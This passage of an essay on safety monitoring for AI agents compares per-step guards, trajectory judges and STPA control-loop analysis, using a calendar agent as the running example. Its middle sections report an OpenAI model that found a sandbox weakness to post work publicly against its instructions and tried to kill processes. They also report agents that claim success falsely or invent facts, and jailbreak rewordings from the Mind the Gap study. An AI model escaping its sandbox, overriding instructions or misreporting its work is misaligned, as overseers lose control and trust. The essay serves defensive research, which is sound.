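A guard that judges finished trajectories well may not judge single steps well. AgentDoG, another guard for agents, does reasonably well on finished trajectories but barely better than chance on single steps. Llama Guard 3 shows an even larger contrast between the two step benchmarks, which is lost when its scores are averaged. It beat StepGuard on one, 82% to 74%, probably because the requests there are often openly harmful, but missed most of the unsafe calls on the other.

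These are open-loop tests, so Zheng and colleagues also ran StepGuard with a live agent on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Compared with no guard, it reduced the attack success rate by 77.3% in relative terms, while the agent's success rate on legitimate tasks fell by 2.8 percentage points. The result covers one underlying agent, and an attacker who studied the guard might do better than the benchmarks' attacks. Still, it is direct evidence that checks before each action can prevent harm with a modest loss of task success.

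StepGuard reads the user's request, the available tools and all earlier steps along with the proposed call. Other designs use less context. The guard in *SafeHarness* (2026) rates each call as safe, uncertain or unsafe after reading a short extract of the task and, when available, the last five steps. If the calendar agent listed its events six steps ago, this guard no longer receives their titles. Long before language-model agents existed, computer scientists studied how much history a check on an ordinary program needs and what the check could prevent if it never made a mistake.

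### Safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats an execution of a program as a sequence of states and a *property* as a set of such sequences. A program has a property if all its executions are in the set. The paper distinguishes two kinds of property.

A *safety property* requires that some bad thing never happens. If an execution σ violates the property P, there must be a point at which the violation becomes irreparable:

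σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation β, σᵢβ ∉ P

Here σᵢ stands for the first i states of σ. "No email goes to a stranger" is a safety property, because once the agent has emailed a stranger, nothing it does later can make the run compliant.

A *liveness property* requires that some good thing eventually happens. However badly a run has gone so far, it can still end well:

for every finite beginning α, there is a continuation β such that αβ ∈ P

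"Every update is eventually followed by an email" is a liveness property, because an agent that has put off the email for fifty steps can still send it at the fifty-first. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. They use "safety" as a technical term that does not refer to severity. Liveness failures can also harm people, such as someone who never hears that her meeting has moved.

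The calendar agent's notification rule combines a safety property and a liveness property. The ban on unrelated actions between an update and its emails is a safety property, because one such action breaks the rule permanently. But an agent could obey the ban by updating the meeting and then doing nothing, so the rule also requires it to send the emails, which is a liveness property.

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it if the next one would break a rule. Such a monitor has access to the past steps and the proposed one, but not to future steps. If a run is unacceptable as it stands but would become acceptable after one more step, the monitor can't let it continue, because the program might stop before taking that step. A halting monitor can therefore enforce only safety properties. Schneider gives the example of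 a seller who has taken a customer's payment. The monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything other than providing the service, but it can't make the seller provide it.

### The notification rule as a state machine

Schneider expressed enforceable rules as automata, machines that change state as they read each action and reject any action that has no transition from the current state. The automaton for the safety part of the notification rule must record in its state who still has to be emailed.

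| Current state | Proposed action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is owed an email | Update an event | The event's other attendees are owed one |
| Nobody is owed an email | Anything else | No change |
| Someone is owed an email | Email one of those people about the update | Remove that person from the list |
| Someone is owed an email | Anything else | Reject the action |

Suppose Bob's meeting has a third participant, Ana. The table below shows the machine's runs on two sequences that differ only in the last step.

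| Step | Compliant run | Still owed | Violating run | Still owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List events | Nobody | List events | Nobody |
| 2 | Ask the user about 3 pm | Nobody | Ask the user about 3 pm | Nobody |
| 3 | Move the meeting | Bob, Ana | Move the meeting | Bob, Ana |
| 4 | Email Bob | Ana | Email Bob | Ana |
| 5 | Email Ana | Nobody | List events | Rejected |

The machine acts as a per-step check because it rejects the second listing before the listing runs, but the rule it enforces is about a sequence of calls. A memoryless check, which uses only the current call, could not enforce this rule because the listings at steps 1 and 5 of the violating run are the same call. It would have to either allow both and miss the violation, or block both and prevent the agent from ever looking at the calendar.

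The machine needs little memory, because it only has to store a list of names and can discard the rest of the transcript. A window of recent steps suits this rule less well. With a dozen attendees, the update would drop out of a five-step window before several of them had been told about it.

When the machine halts the violating run, though, Ana still doesn't know that the meeting has moved. Halting works well against a program about to steal a file, because the file stays where it was. But an agent stopped halfway through a task may leave things worse than if it had never started.

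### Adding and holding back actions

A monitor that can do more than halt the agent could help Ana. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) described monitors that can also suppress a program's actions or insert new ones. An inserting monitor could email Ana itself, using a template with the new time. A suppressing monitor could hold back the calendar update, report success to the agent, and release everything together once the agent had written both emails. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

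*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) proves that such monitors can enforce more than safety properties. For runs that may never end, they can enforce what the paper calls *renewal properties*, in which an infinite run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings are valid. A program must also be able to decide whether a finite run complies, and doing nothing must count as compliance. If every run ends, as an agent's normally does, monitors can enforce any rule that meets these two conditions. In theory, this includes the whole notification rule, because a monitor that holds back an update until the emails are ready never leaves an attendee uninformed.

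The proof assumes that the monitor can simulate an action without carrying it out. Ligatti and colleagues point out that this fails for email when a program needs a reply, because nobody can reply to a message that wasn't sent. Agents run into this problem constantly. If the calendar agent asks Bob whether 3 pm suits him, the monitor has to send the question. If the agent requests a list of events, the monitor can't make one up. Notifications are easier because the agent doesn't need an answer. Even then, the calendar might reject the held-back update after the agent has told the user that the meeting has moved.

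Feedback like TS-Flow's is gentler than halting and may save a useful run, but it doesn't let a monitor enforce more rules. Schneider found that a monitor that can halt a program can enforce the same set of rules whether or not it can also notify the program of an error and let it substitute another step. SafeHarness can return an agent to an earlier checkpoint after blocking a call, but this doesn't undo effects such as an email that has already been sent.

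### Writing the rule and seeing the events

A check with memory can therefore enforce many rules about sequences if someone can write the rule down and the monitor receives every event the rule refers to. Both conditions can be hard to meet for agents.

Schneider warned that a rule against sending messages works only if the monitor recognises every way to send one. An agent that can run its own scripts might send email without using the email tool, and some calendars send notices automatically when an event changes. If the machine above counts an update when the agent requests it rather than when the calendar confirms it, a failed update would leave the agent able to do nothing except email people about a move that never happened. The monitor's memory must also be out of the agent's reach, or the agent could alter the list of names.

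A monitor that works by halting the agent can enforce a deadline counted in steps, such as "within three steps", by stopping the agent in time. It cannot enforce "within one minute", because the clock keeps running after the agent stops.

The privacy rule is harder still. Whether an email reveals the appointment depends partly on what the agent would have written if the calendar had been different, and a monitor that watches one run can't observe that. Schneider notes that monitors said to control the flow of information actually enforce a stricter rule. One of his examples is a two-state machine that forbids sending any message after reading a file. The ban on emails after listing events, which Doshi and colleagues considered for the calendar agent, has the same form.

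Monitors are easy to combine, since running several at once enforces all their rules, but combining such a ban with other rules may leave the agent with no permitted action. The calendar agent, for example, lists its events before it moves one. With both rules in force, the notification rule would then reject every action except sending the emails, which the privacy rule would reject.

A guard model is a compromise between a total ban and no protection, because it can compare the email with the listing and check whether the email discloses anything from it. It will sometimes be wrong, and even rare false alarms add up over a long run. It would be sensible to use ordinary code to track the order of actions and the model only for questions about meaning, such as whether "noon with Dr Lee" is a private detail.

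Developers can already attach code of this kind to agents. According to AgentTrust, the frameworks LangChain and LlamaIndex provide hooks for it but no built-in safety rules. Invariant Labs publishes a tool that matches patterns in tool calls, and its coverage depends on the policy the user writes. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for programming such checks, supports rules for tool calls, but the conditions in those rules don't account for sequences of steps.

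The developer therefore has to anticipate the failure when writing the policy. The state machine above would accept the run in which repeated moves brought Bob twenty messages. A counter could stop the agent at the fourth move, but only if the developer had thought to add one.

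## The case for judging the whole trajectory

Twenty messages to Bob about one meeting look wrong to anyone who reads them together, so a person reviewing the record of the calendar agent's repeated moves doesn't need a counter to notice the problem. Much of the appeal of judging whole trajectories is that the judge can object to an outcome nobody wrote a rule against.

### Safe steps in an unsafe run

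One reason to judge the whole trajectory is that a run can violate a safety property even when every action is safe given its immediate context. *SafetyDrift* (2026) calls this "safety drift". For example, reading an internal document and sending an email can each be safe, but if the document contains credentials, reading it and then sending an email is a data leak.

The argument depends on the word "immediate". Under Alpern and Schneider's definition, every violation of a safety property has a first step at which it becomes irreparable. A check that remembered the whole run and never misjudged would object at that step, which in this example is the email. The argument therefore applies to checks with no memory or a short one, but not to every per-step check.

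Hong and colleagues distinguish compositional evidence, which means something only in combination, from evidence that is delayed or sparse. They argue that the core difficulty is retaining and combining scattered evidence, as well as spotting a bad turn. Suppose the calendar agent looks up a colleague's schedule. One lookup is routine, but forty in a day with no meeting to arrange would worry most people. Even a check with a complete record of the lookups would need an arbitrary cutoff for when the trouble began.

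*TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes this argument furthest. It treats risk as a state of the run that early context introduces, later observations reinforce, and unsafe behaviour reveals only eventually. On this account, labels on single steps are "conceptually incomplete" as well as expensive to collect.

Step measures are still useful even if these claims are right. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends counting violations by step for rules that must always hold, such as never disclosing a secret. It also recommends reporting how many runs contain any violation, because an agent that looks safe on average can still produce a rare catastrophic chain of actions.

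### A model built for very long runs

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes failures in a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. During limited, monitored use by its own staff, the company noticed unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had missed.

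Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the restricted environment in which an agent runs, but this one often kept trying. In one internal test, it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to submit entries on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then submitting its work publicly. A short test is unlikely to show what a model does after an hour of failed attempts.

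This case only partly supports the trajectory view. The public submission broke an explicit instruction, so a check that retained the instruction and had access to the submission might have blocked it. The hour of attempts is better evidence because it showed where the run was heading before the breach. In another episode, individually acceptable steps added up to an outcome that the company's controls were supposed to block. OpenAI concludes that a safeguard must assess the outcome a sequence of actions is working toward, as well as whether each action is allowed.

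The company paused internal access and made several changes before restoring it. It built new evaluations from the incidents, because tests should match real use in the kind and length of runs. It also trained the model further, partly because its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. It gave users better tools for inspecting a session and added a monitor that checks each run, as it develops, for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm.

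To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks on which the model had previously misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. OpenAI reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions and that everything they missed was of low severity. It notes in a footnote that the model doesn't always attempt the same misaligned action again, because its outputs vary and the company could not reconstruct the environments perfectly. This complicates any replay of a system that acts on its surroundings.

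The severity ratings also deserve some caution. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. The command timed out before it could run. An FMEA ranks a failure by the worst consequence that could follow, so an analyst would want to know what else was running on the machine before calling this failure minor.

This is the company's own account, and the company doesn't report how many sessions the monitor watched, what share of bad runs it caught, or how often it interrupted good ones. As of July, the company had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. But the training, the evaluations and the monitor all changed together, so we can't tell how much the monitor contributed. The monitor's first version was deliberately conservative, and the company was still tuning it to interrupt less,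 which suggests that false alarms were common enough to be a nuisance.

### The model alone and the model in an agent

Tests that examine a model without the agent around it can also miss failures. In *Mind the Gap*, Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025) attacked GPT-OSS-20B both on its own and inside an agent system. They built AgentSeer, a tool that breaks a recorded run into separate model calls and shows which agents, tools and memories each call involved. Their test system was a sales assistant for an online shop, made up of six cooperating agents. Four user requests produced 29 model calls.

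The researchers began with 38 harmful requests that the model refuses when asked directly. A second model reworded each request up to four times, and 15 of the 38 (39%) succeeded against the model on its own. They then inserted those 15 prompts into the context of each of the 29 calls, and the success rate ranged from 13% to 87% depending on the call. Each rate is based on only 15 prompts, so chance explains some of the spread, but probably not all of it.

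Next they took 15 of the requests that had failed against the model alone and tried them again inside each context, with up to five rewordings. On average, 46% succeeded in contexts with tool calls and 37% in the others. Wicaksono and colleagues call these "agentic-only" vulnerabilities, which is probably too strong. The requests were chosen because they had failed in one round against the model alone, and some might also have succeeded in a second round, but the researchers report none. Successful prompts also lost 50% to 80% of their effectiveness when reused in identical contexts, so luck played a large part.

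A two-model version of the study, also titled *Mind the Gap*, adds Gemini 2.0 Flash. When Gemini was tested on its own, half of the attacks succeeded. Across both models, attack success rates were 24% to 60% higher, in relative terms, in contexts with tool calls.

So a developer can't infer how an agent will respond at a given step from how its model responds in isolation. But the experiments kept each context fixed, so they don't show how vulnerability changes over a session. They also support checking each step with a memory of earlier steps as much as they support judging the whole run, since both methods can use the context.

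### Judging finished runs

Research on trajectory judges mostly tests whether they can tell safe runs from unsafe ones. *ATBench* contains 1,000 synthetic runs, 503 safe and 497 unsafe, averaging nine turns. Its developers generated safe and unsafe versions from the same outline. The agent mishandles the risk in the unsafe version, while in the safe version the risk is absent or the agent handles it correctly. Some runs have a delayed trigger, where something harmless at the start becomes dangerous several turns later. Five reviewers checked every run and changed only five of the safe/unsafe labels.

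Many of the risks in *ATBench* come from an attacker or a corrupted tool. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies runs in which nobody attacks, the tools are valid and the agent fails on its own. In one example, a hotel address lookup times out, and the agent tells the user that it has retrieved the address and that the hotel is directly on the beach. Other failures include booking a hotel when the user only wanted a comparison, and transferring money without confirming the recipient.

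The benchmark has 596 runs with an average of 24 steps. Of these, 536 are synthetic and 60 are reconstructions of patterns from audits of office agents. To make the unsafe synthetic runs, the researchers started with safe ones and inserted one to three faults. They kept a run only if three annotators independently accepted it.

Both benchmarks summarise results with F1 scores, which combine the share of unsafe runs that a judge finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. F1 scores do not show the false-alarm rate, but readers can calculate it from the published figures. The last row of the table comes from a separate test in which Wang and colleagues cut off each unsafe run just after its first risky action.

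| Benchmark | Judge | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | GPT-5.4 | 87% | 40% |
| ATBench | Gemini 3 Flash | 71% | 18% |
| ATBench | AgentDoG | 89% | 61% |
| HINTBench, complete runs | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 24% |
| HINTBench, partial runs | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 7% |

GPT-5.4 has the best F1 score on *ATBench*, 76.7%, but it wrongly flags two in five safe runs. Gemini 3 Flash scores slightly lower but raises less than half as many false alarms. Which judge is better depends on how common unsafe runs are, and in *ATBench* they make up half of all runs.

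GPT-5.4 flagged 96% of the long runs with delayed triggers and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 78%. Both rates were higher than for unsafe runs in general, so delayed triggers were not the main obstacle for strong judges. Four of the ten judges, two general models and two guards, flagged 10% or less of these runs. However, the average run in *ATBench* is only about 4,000 tokens, and the delays in a day-long session would be far greater.

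Explaining the verdict is much harder. GPT-5.4 named the correct type of failure in 13.5% of the unsafe runs. Human annotators agreed with the benchmark's label on 67% of a sample, so the categories are somewhat ambiguous, but that accounts for only part of GPT-5.4's low accuracy. A developer can't rely on such a judge to explain what went wrong in a run it labels "unsafe".

On HINTBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best average F1 score, 80, compared with 91 for trained human evaluators. Specialised guards did much worse with their standard prompts, and the best scored 53. Most of them are designed to detect attacks or harmful content, so they may miss an agent that simply invents an address.

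### Verdicts during the run

A trajectory judge can reach the correct verdict too late to prevent harm. When the long-running model posted its contest entry, OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. To prevent such harm, the judge must reach its verdict partway through the run.

The last two rows of the table suggest how much harder this is. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 88% of complete unsafe runs but only 40% of those that stopped just after the first risky action. The shorter runs already included the faulty action, but the judge often did not flag it without seeing more of the run. Part of the difference may arise because complete runs can contain up to three faults, which gives the judge more chances to notice one. The result still supports the claim that evidence builds up over a run, but verdicts that depend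 on later evidence are less useful for prevention.

Li and colleagues designed TRACES to estimate risk as the run unfolds. A separate language model reads the run, and TRACES uses the numbers that this model computes internally at each step. A small network carries a summary forward from step to step and updates the estimate:

qₜ = P(the run is unsafe, given steps 1 to t)

TRACES raises an alarm if its estimate qₜ passes a threshold. The training data has labels only for whole runs. For safe runs, training pushes the estimate down at every step. For unsafe runs, it pushes the estimate up, weakly at first and more strongly towards the end.

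Li and colleagues also tested altered versions on *ATBench*. One scored each step separately and combined the scores, without carrying a summary forward. Another was trained on data that labeled every step of an unsafe run as unsafe.

| Version | Unsafe runs flagged by the end | Flagged before the end | Early alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full TRACES | 92% | 41% | 76% |
| Steps scored separately | 62% | 23% | 96% |
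| Every step given the run's label | 96% | 87% | 57% |

The full version found far more unsafe runs than the one that scored steps separately, so the order and accumulation of evidence carry information. But it flagged fewer than half of the unsafe runs before they ended (a version with a different reading model flagged 48%), and about a quarter of its early alarms were false. Scoring steps separately produced fewer early alarms, but they were almost always correct. A developer might reasonably let the step-by-step monitor block actions and use the full version to call for a closer look.

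The last row shows that applying the run's label to each of its steps makes a monitor raise the alarm too readily, which gives some support to the complaint about step labels. However, the study didn't train a monitor on labels that annotators had placed on the risky steps themselves, so the "conceptually incomplete" claim hasn't been tested.

A monitor can also stop a run too soon. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) marks two points in each of 1,139 synthetic runs: the turn with the first visible sign of risk, and the turn at which continuing would lead to irreversible harm. A well-timed monitor stops the agent between the two. In one run, the first point is a warning that certain files are critical, and the second is the agent's command to delete them without confirmation.

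Sun and colleagues tested 16 language models that read the record of a run as it grew and decided at every turn whether to interrupt. On average, the models interrupted 46.6% of the runs before any sign of risk had appeared and only 0.4% too late. The best model, GPT-4o, stopped the agent at the right time and named the right kind of risk in 40.7% of runs. Smaller models often reacted to alarming words, and their performance largely collapsed when the researchers replaced those words with neutral ones. Every run in the benchmark eventually becomes dangerous, so an early interruption counts only as bad timing. In ordinary use, where most runs never become dangerous, interrupting this early would produce many false alarms.

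Training data may be part of the problem. *StepSafe* (2026) points out that the labels used to train existing monitors identify unsafe runs or unsafe steps, but not the last step at which intervention still prevents harm. The two marks in PASTABench nearly supply this information, although language models proposed them and people then checked them.

### The cost of reading long records

Most of these benchmarks use runs of a few dozen steps at most, whereas OpenAI's model could work for hours or days. Performance on short records is a poor guide to performance on long ones. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven monitors that were near-perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted the drop. Developers therefore have to test a monitor on records as long as those they intend it to review.

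Longer records also take more compute to read, especially if the judge rereads everything after every step. Suppose a run has 100 steps of 1,000 tokens each. A reviewer at the end reads 100,000 tokens. A monitor that rereads the whole record after each step reads 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and so on up to 100,000, for a total of about 5 million, roughly fifty times as many. A running summary like the one in TRACES avoids most of this repetition, but the monitor then depends on the summary to keep the right details.

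Judging every step can also slow the agent down. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), a study of false successes, in which agents claim to have completed tasks they failed, reports that one call to a language-model judge takes about four seconds. A call after each of 100 steps would add nearly seven minutes if the agent waited for every verdict. A small statistical classifier in the same study took about a millisecond. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of the false successes, while the best language-model judge found 13%, slightly more than the 10% expected from random selection. The study concerns failed tasks rather than dangerous ones, but it gives reason not to assume that a language model that reads text well will also be good at judging an agent's record.

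### What a flagged run means

In most deployments, harmful runs are presumably rare, which makes false alarms more important than the benchmarks suggest. Suppose that 1 run in 1,000 is harmful, and that a trajectory monitor catches 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. These figures are illustrative. Over 100,000 runs:

| | Runs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 |
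| Harmless | 99,900 | 1,998 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,088 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 flagged runs, about 4%, are harmful. If each flag pauses the user's session, about 96% of pauses will be false alarms, and users might soon press "continue" without looking.

The monitor in this example is also much better than the judges in the benchmarks. With Gemini 3 Flash's rates on *ATBench*, about 1 flagged run in 260 would be harmful, and with GPT-5.4's, about 1 in 450. These figures are too pessimistic, because the benchmark's safe runs are deliberately similar to its unsafe ones and most ordinary runs would be easier to recognize as safe. But they show why a good F1 score on a balanced benchmark is weak evidence that people could work with the alarms.

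Checking each step doesn't escape the problem. A check that wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless steps has 100 chances to do so in a 100-step run. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

This is nearly five times the trajectory monitor's 2%. To match the monitor, the step check would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.02% per step. False alarms probably cluster, because whatever misleads a check at one step is often still there at the next. Clustering helps here because the same number of false alarms falls on fewer runs, although it made the detector's misses more dangerous in the five-frame example.

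The comparison also depends on when the trajectory monitor gives its verdict. A reviewer who reads the finished record has one chance to be wrong. A monitor that gives a verdict after each of 100 steps has 100 chances, like the step check, so the 2% rate applies to it only if someone has measured that rate over whole runs. The consequences of an error also differ. If a step check wrongly blocks one email, the agent may finish its task another way, whereas a monitor that pauses the session stops all work until a person responds.

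Some evidence suggests that a company can keep alarms rare at a large scale. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI used a system to review tens of millions of internal coding runs after the fact over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, at most about 1 in 10,000, and many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level. The monitor reportedly flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but its detection rate is unknown because employees can report only what they notice.

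Where alarms are more frequent, a second review can make them manageable. If another judge with the same error rates reviewed the 2,088 flagged runs, and its errors were independent of the first judge's, it would flag 81 harmful runs and about 40 harmless ones. Two-thirds of the remaining alarms would be real, but 19 harmful runs would be missed instead of 10. Real judges are unlikely to be fully independent, since they may well misjudge the same runs. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, the scores of the classifier and the language-model judge had a correlation of 0.41, and each caught some false successes that the other missed. Two judges of different kinds should therefore remove more false alarms than two copies of the same one.

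## The case for analysing the control loop

A second judge reduces false alarms but does not change the agent. Suppose the calendar agent repeatedly moves a meeting because it cannot see when Bob is free. A monitor can stop it at the fourth move, but the agent will start the next run with the same problem. A third approach treats both bad steps and bad trajectories as symptoms. To find the cause, the analyst asks who controls what, what feedback each controller gets, and what picture of the situation it acts on.

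Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed this approach. In her accident model, safety means keeping a system within limits, and preventing part failures is only one way to do that. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a car rental company in Washington state whose anti-theft device disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Ferries move cars with their engines off, so the rental cars disabled themselves on the crossing. The ferry service stopped until tow trucks removed them, although the device and the ferry had both worked as designed. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) makes a similar point about the Texas City refinery explosion. The explosion's causes included an overfilled tower and trailers too close to a hazardous unit, and few of them involved random equipment failures.

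*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), which sorted faults in agent software by type, symptom and root cause, found that failures rarely stay within one component. This is weaker support for analysing the control loop than it seems, because a failure that spreads may still have begun with one broken part, and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is good at tracing such failures.

### From losses to constraints

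STPA turns the approach into a procedure. The analyst first asks the stakeholders what they value and rewrites each answer as a loss. For the calendar agent, a leak is a loss because the user values privacy, and a missed meeting is a loss because attendees value knowing when their meetings are.

Next come the hazards. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten, and each hazard must describe the whole system and be something its designers can influence. Three would do for the calendar agent:

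- H1: Private details of an event are on their way to someone who is not entitled to them.
- H2: An attendee has the wrong time for a meeting.
- H3: The calendar differs from what the user agreed to.

"The model invents a fact" is a possible cause of a hazard, so it does not belong on the list of hazards. An analyst who lists causes this early tends to overlook the less obvious ones.

Inverting a hazard gives a *constraint*. For H2, the constraint is that every attendee must have the correct time. A second kind of constraint applies if the hazard occurs anyway. If an attendee has the wrong time, the system must detect and correct this before the meeting starts. A rule that only forbids actions can't satisfy this second kind of constraint, because the system must act to recover.

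### Drawing the loop

The analyst then draws the *control structure*, a diagram of the controllers and the processes they control, with commands going down and feedback coming up. Each controller has a *process model*, an internal picture of what it controls, and accidents often start when that picture is wrong. The software on the Mars Polar Lander had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown. Sensors on the legs gave false signals when the legs unfolded, so the software registered a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. Engineers knew the sensors did this, but it wasn't in the software's requirements.

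For the calendar agent, the user is at the top, the agent in the middle, and the calendar and email services at the bottom. The user sends requests and approvals down to the agent, which sends updates and emails down to the services. Listings and confirmations come back up. The agent is therefore both a process the user controls and a controller of the services. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) draw attention to this double role in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They add that an AI system can do exactly what it was trained to do and still create a hazard.

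Sometimes a developer can find a flaw from the diagram alone. The user approves the move to 3 pm, but no arrow carries the text of the email to the user before it goes out, so the user has the authority to decide what Bob learns but lacks the information to use it. If the agent can list only the user's own events, no arrow comes from the attendees' calendars, and the agent can discover a clash only by moving the meeting and waiting for someone to object. A developer could fix both problems before the first run by adding a preview of the email and a way to look up when people are free.

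A downward arrow means only that a controller can send a command, so the analyst must still ask what happens if the recipient ignores it. This suits language models, which do not always follow instructions.

### Four ways an action can be unsafe

The next stage examines every command in the diagram for *unsafe control actions*, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types, which form the rows of this table for the calendar agent.

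| Type | Updating an event | Emailing attendees |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The user has agreed to 3 pm, but the agent leaves the meeting at noon (H3) | The meeting has moved, but the agent never tells Bob or Ana (H2) |
| Given when unsafe | The agent moves a different meeting from the one the user agreed to move (H3) | The agent emails Bob about the move and mentions the user's medical appointment (H1) |
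| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent moves the meeting before the user has answered (H3) | The agent announces 3 pm before the calendar has accepted the change, and the change then fails (H2) |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Does not apply | The agent emails Bob and stops before it gets to Ana (H2) |

The fourth type applies only to actions that last. A calendar update is a single call, so its cell is empty. "Notify the attendees" lasts because it takes several emails. If an analyst lists each email as a separate command, none of the commands lasts, and Ana's missing email goes under the first type. Leveson and Thomas show the same thing with aircraft brakes, where the same problem goes in a different cell depending on whether braking is treated as one long command or as separate start and stop commands.

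Each entry needs a context, because an action that was always unsafe would not be in the design. The context must describe the actual conditions, not the controller's belief about them. For example, "The agent announces 3 pm when the calendar still shows noon" is a proper entry, but "The agent announces 3 pm because it thinks the update worked" mixes the unsafe action with one of its causes.

Leveson and Thomas say that the four types are provably complete, but this guarantee doesn't extend to the contexts. The table has a place for the twenty messages to Bob because a context can include earlier actions, as when the agent moves a meeting that it has already moved twice that day without checking for clashes. Someone still has to think of that context, but the table is more helpful than a blank page because it makes the analyst ask, for each command, when it would be wrong to give it.

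### Finding the causes

Finally, the analyst writes *loss scenarios*, which explain how an unsafe action could happen. For example, an agent might announce 3 pm when the calendar still shows noon. The calendar may have returned an error that the agent misread, or returned nothing because the connection timed out. It may have acknowledged the request, which the agent took as success, and then rejected the change a minute later. Or the update tool may give no confirmation, so the agent has to assume the change was made. According to Leveson and Thomas, a common flaw in controllers is to assume that an earlier command worked.

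A per-step judge would at best mark the email as wrong in all four cases, and a trajectory-level judge might also detect the failed update. But the remedies differ. Further training might help with the misread error, but the misleading reply and the missing confirmation are faults in the tool that a better model would also encounter.

Scenarios also cover cases in which the controller acts correctly and the result is still hazardous. If the agent emails Ana promptly but the mail server holds the message until the evening, she has the wrong time all afternoon, even though none of the agent's steps contains an error.

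### How Doshi and colleagues reached their two rules

Doshi and colleagues used a shorter version of STPA to derive the calendar agent's privacy and notification rules. They listed the stakeholders, restated the user's wish for privacy and the attendees' wish for timely news as losses, and asked which system behaviour could cause each loss. They then decided which losses were important enough to address and wrote two requirements.

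The first requires notification emails to contain only the essential details of the event (its time, location, title and description). They must leave out private information, such as the reason for a change, unless the user explicitly authorises it. The second requires the agent to promptly notify all the other attendees when it updates an event.

A language model might interpret such sentences differently from run to run, and a program can't verify them. Doshi and colleagues therefore translated each one into a formal specification. The first became the privacy rule, which governs how information flows, and the second became the notification rule, which governs the order of calls.

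The translation slightly changed the second requirement. "Promptly" refers to time, but the notification rule requires only that the emails follow the update with no other action in between. An agent that makes the update and then waits an hour without doing anything else before sending the emails satisfies the specification, but the attendees have the wrong time for that hour.

The derivation skips the control structure and the four types of unsafe action, so it can't show how much those stages contribute. Doshi and colleagues mention that the agent might reschedule a high-priority meeting or overwrite a critical event, but neither requirement covers these failures. They offer the two requirements as examples, and a full analysis would presumably go further. In the table above, the analyst finds the risk of moving the wrong meeting as soon as they ask when an update would be unsafe.

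A program also needs information about which data are private before it can apply the privacy rule. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard whose annotations are minimal and optional. Doshi and colleagues propose that every tool declare what it can do, how confidential its data are and how far the agent should trust its output. A separate program could then check each call against the rules before it runs.

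### What the Alloy check covers

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in Alloy, a language for describing a system in formal logic. Its analyser searches for cases where a stated property fails. Their model contains execution steps, tools, and messages with labels for confidentiality and integrity. It defines a leak as a state where private data reaches a tool not authorised to receive it.

The analyser explored every possible trace, or sequence of steps, up to a fixed size. Without the rules, it quickly found traces in which private data ended up in an external email. With the rules in force, and with safeguards such as user confirmation at the required points, it found no violations. Useful traces were still possible, including one in which the agent creates an event, reschedules it and emails the participants without leaking anything. This shows that the rules did not prevent leaks simply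 by blocking every action.

The search doesn't cover traces beyond the fixed size. That matters little for this leak, which takes only a listing and an email. A more serious limit is that the analyser detects only violations that someone has defined. Sending Bob twenty messages breaks neither rule, so even a longer search wouldn't flag it.

The result also depends on the labels. In the formal model, private data are labelled as private, and anything derived from them inherits the label. A real agent might turn the appointment into "something personal at noon", and a program would then have to recognise that the phrase came from a private event. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that would intercept the calls, and they left for future work how often it would interrupt users for confirmation. The check shows that the two kinds of rule can work together in a simplified design,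 but no deployed agent has yet followed them.

### The FMEA row again

The FMEA row for the email tool describes a message that discloses private details, which corresponds to one cell of the STPA table. STPA adds an email that never arrives, an announcement that comes before the calendar has accepted the change, an update without the user's answer, and a notification that stops halfway. A careful FMEA would also identify some of these, but it has trouble with failures that depend on another row.

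Analysing the control loop adds most clearly to an FMEA by finding problems in which no part fails. For example, the user approves the move without seeing the email, and the agent can't see when Bob is free. An FMEA lists the ways each existing part might fail, so it has no row for a feedback path that nobody built.

The FMEA row has scores that the STPA table lacks, so a team can use it to decide what to fix first.

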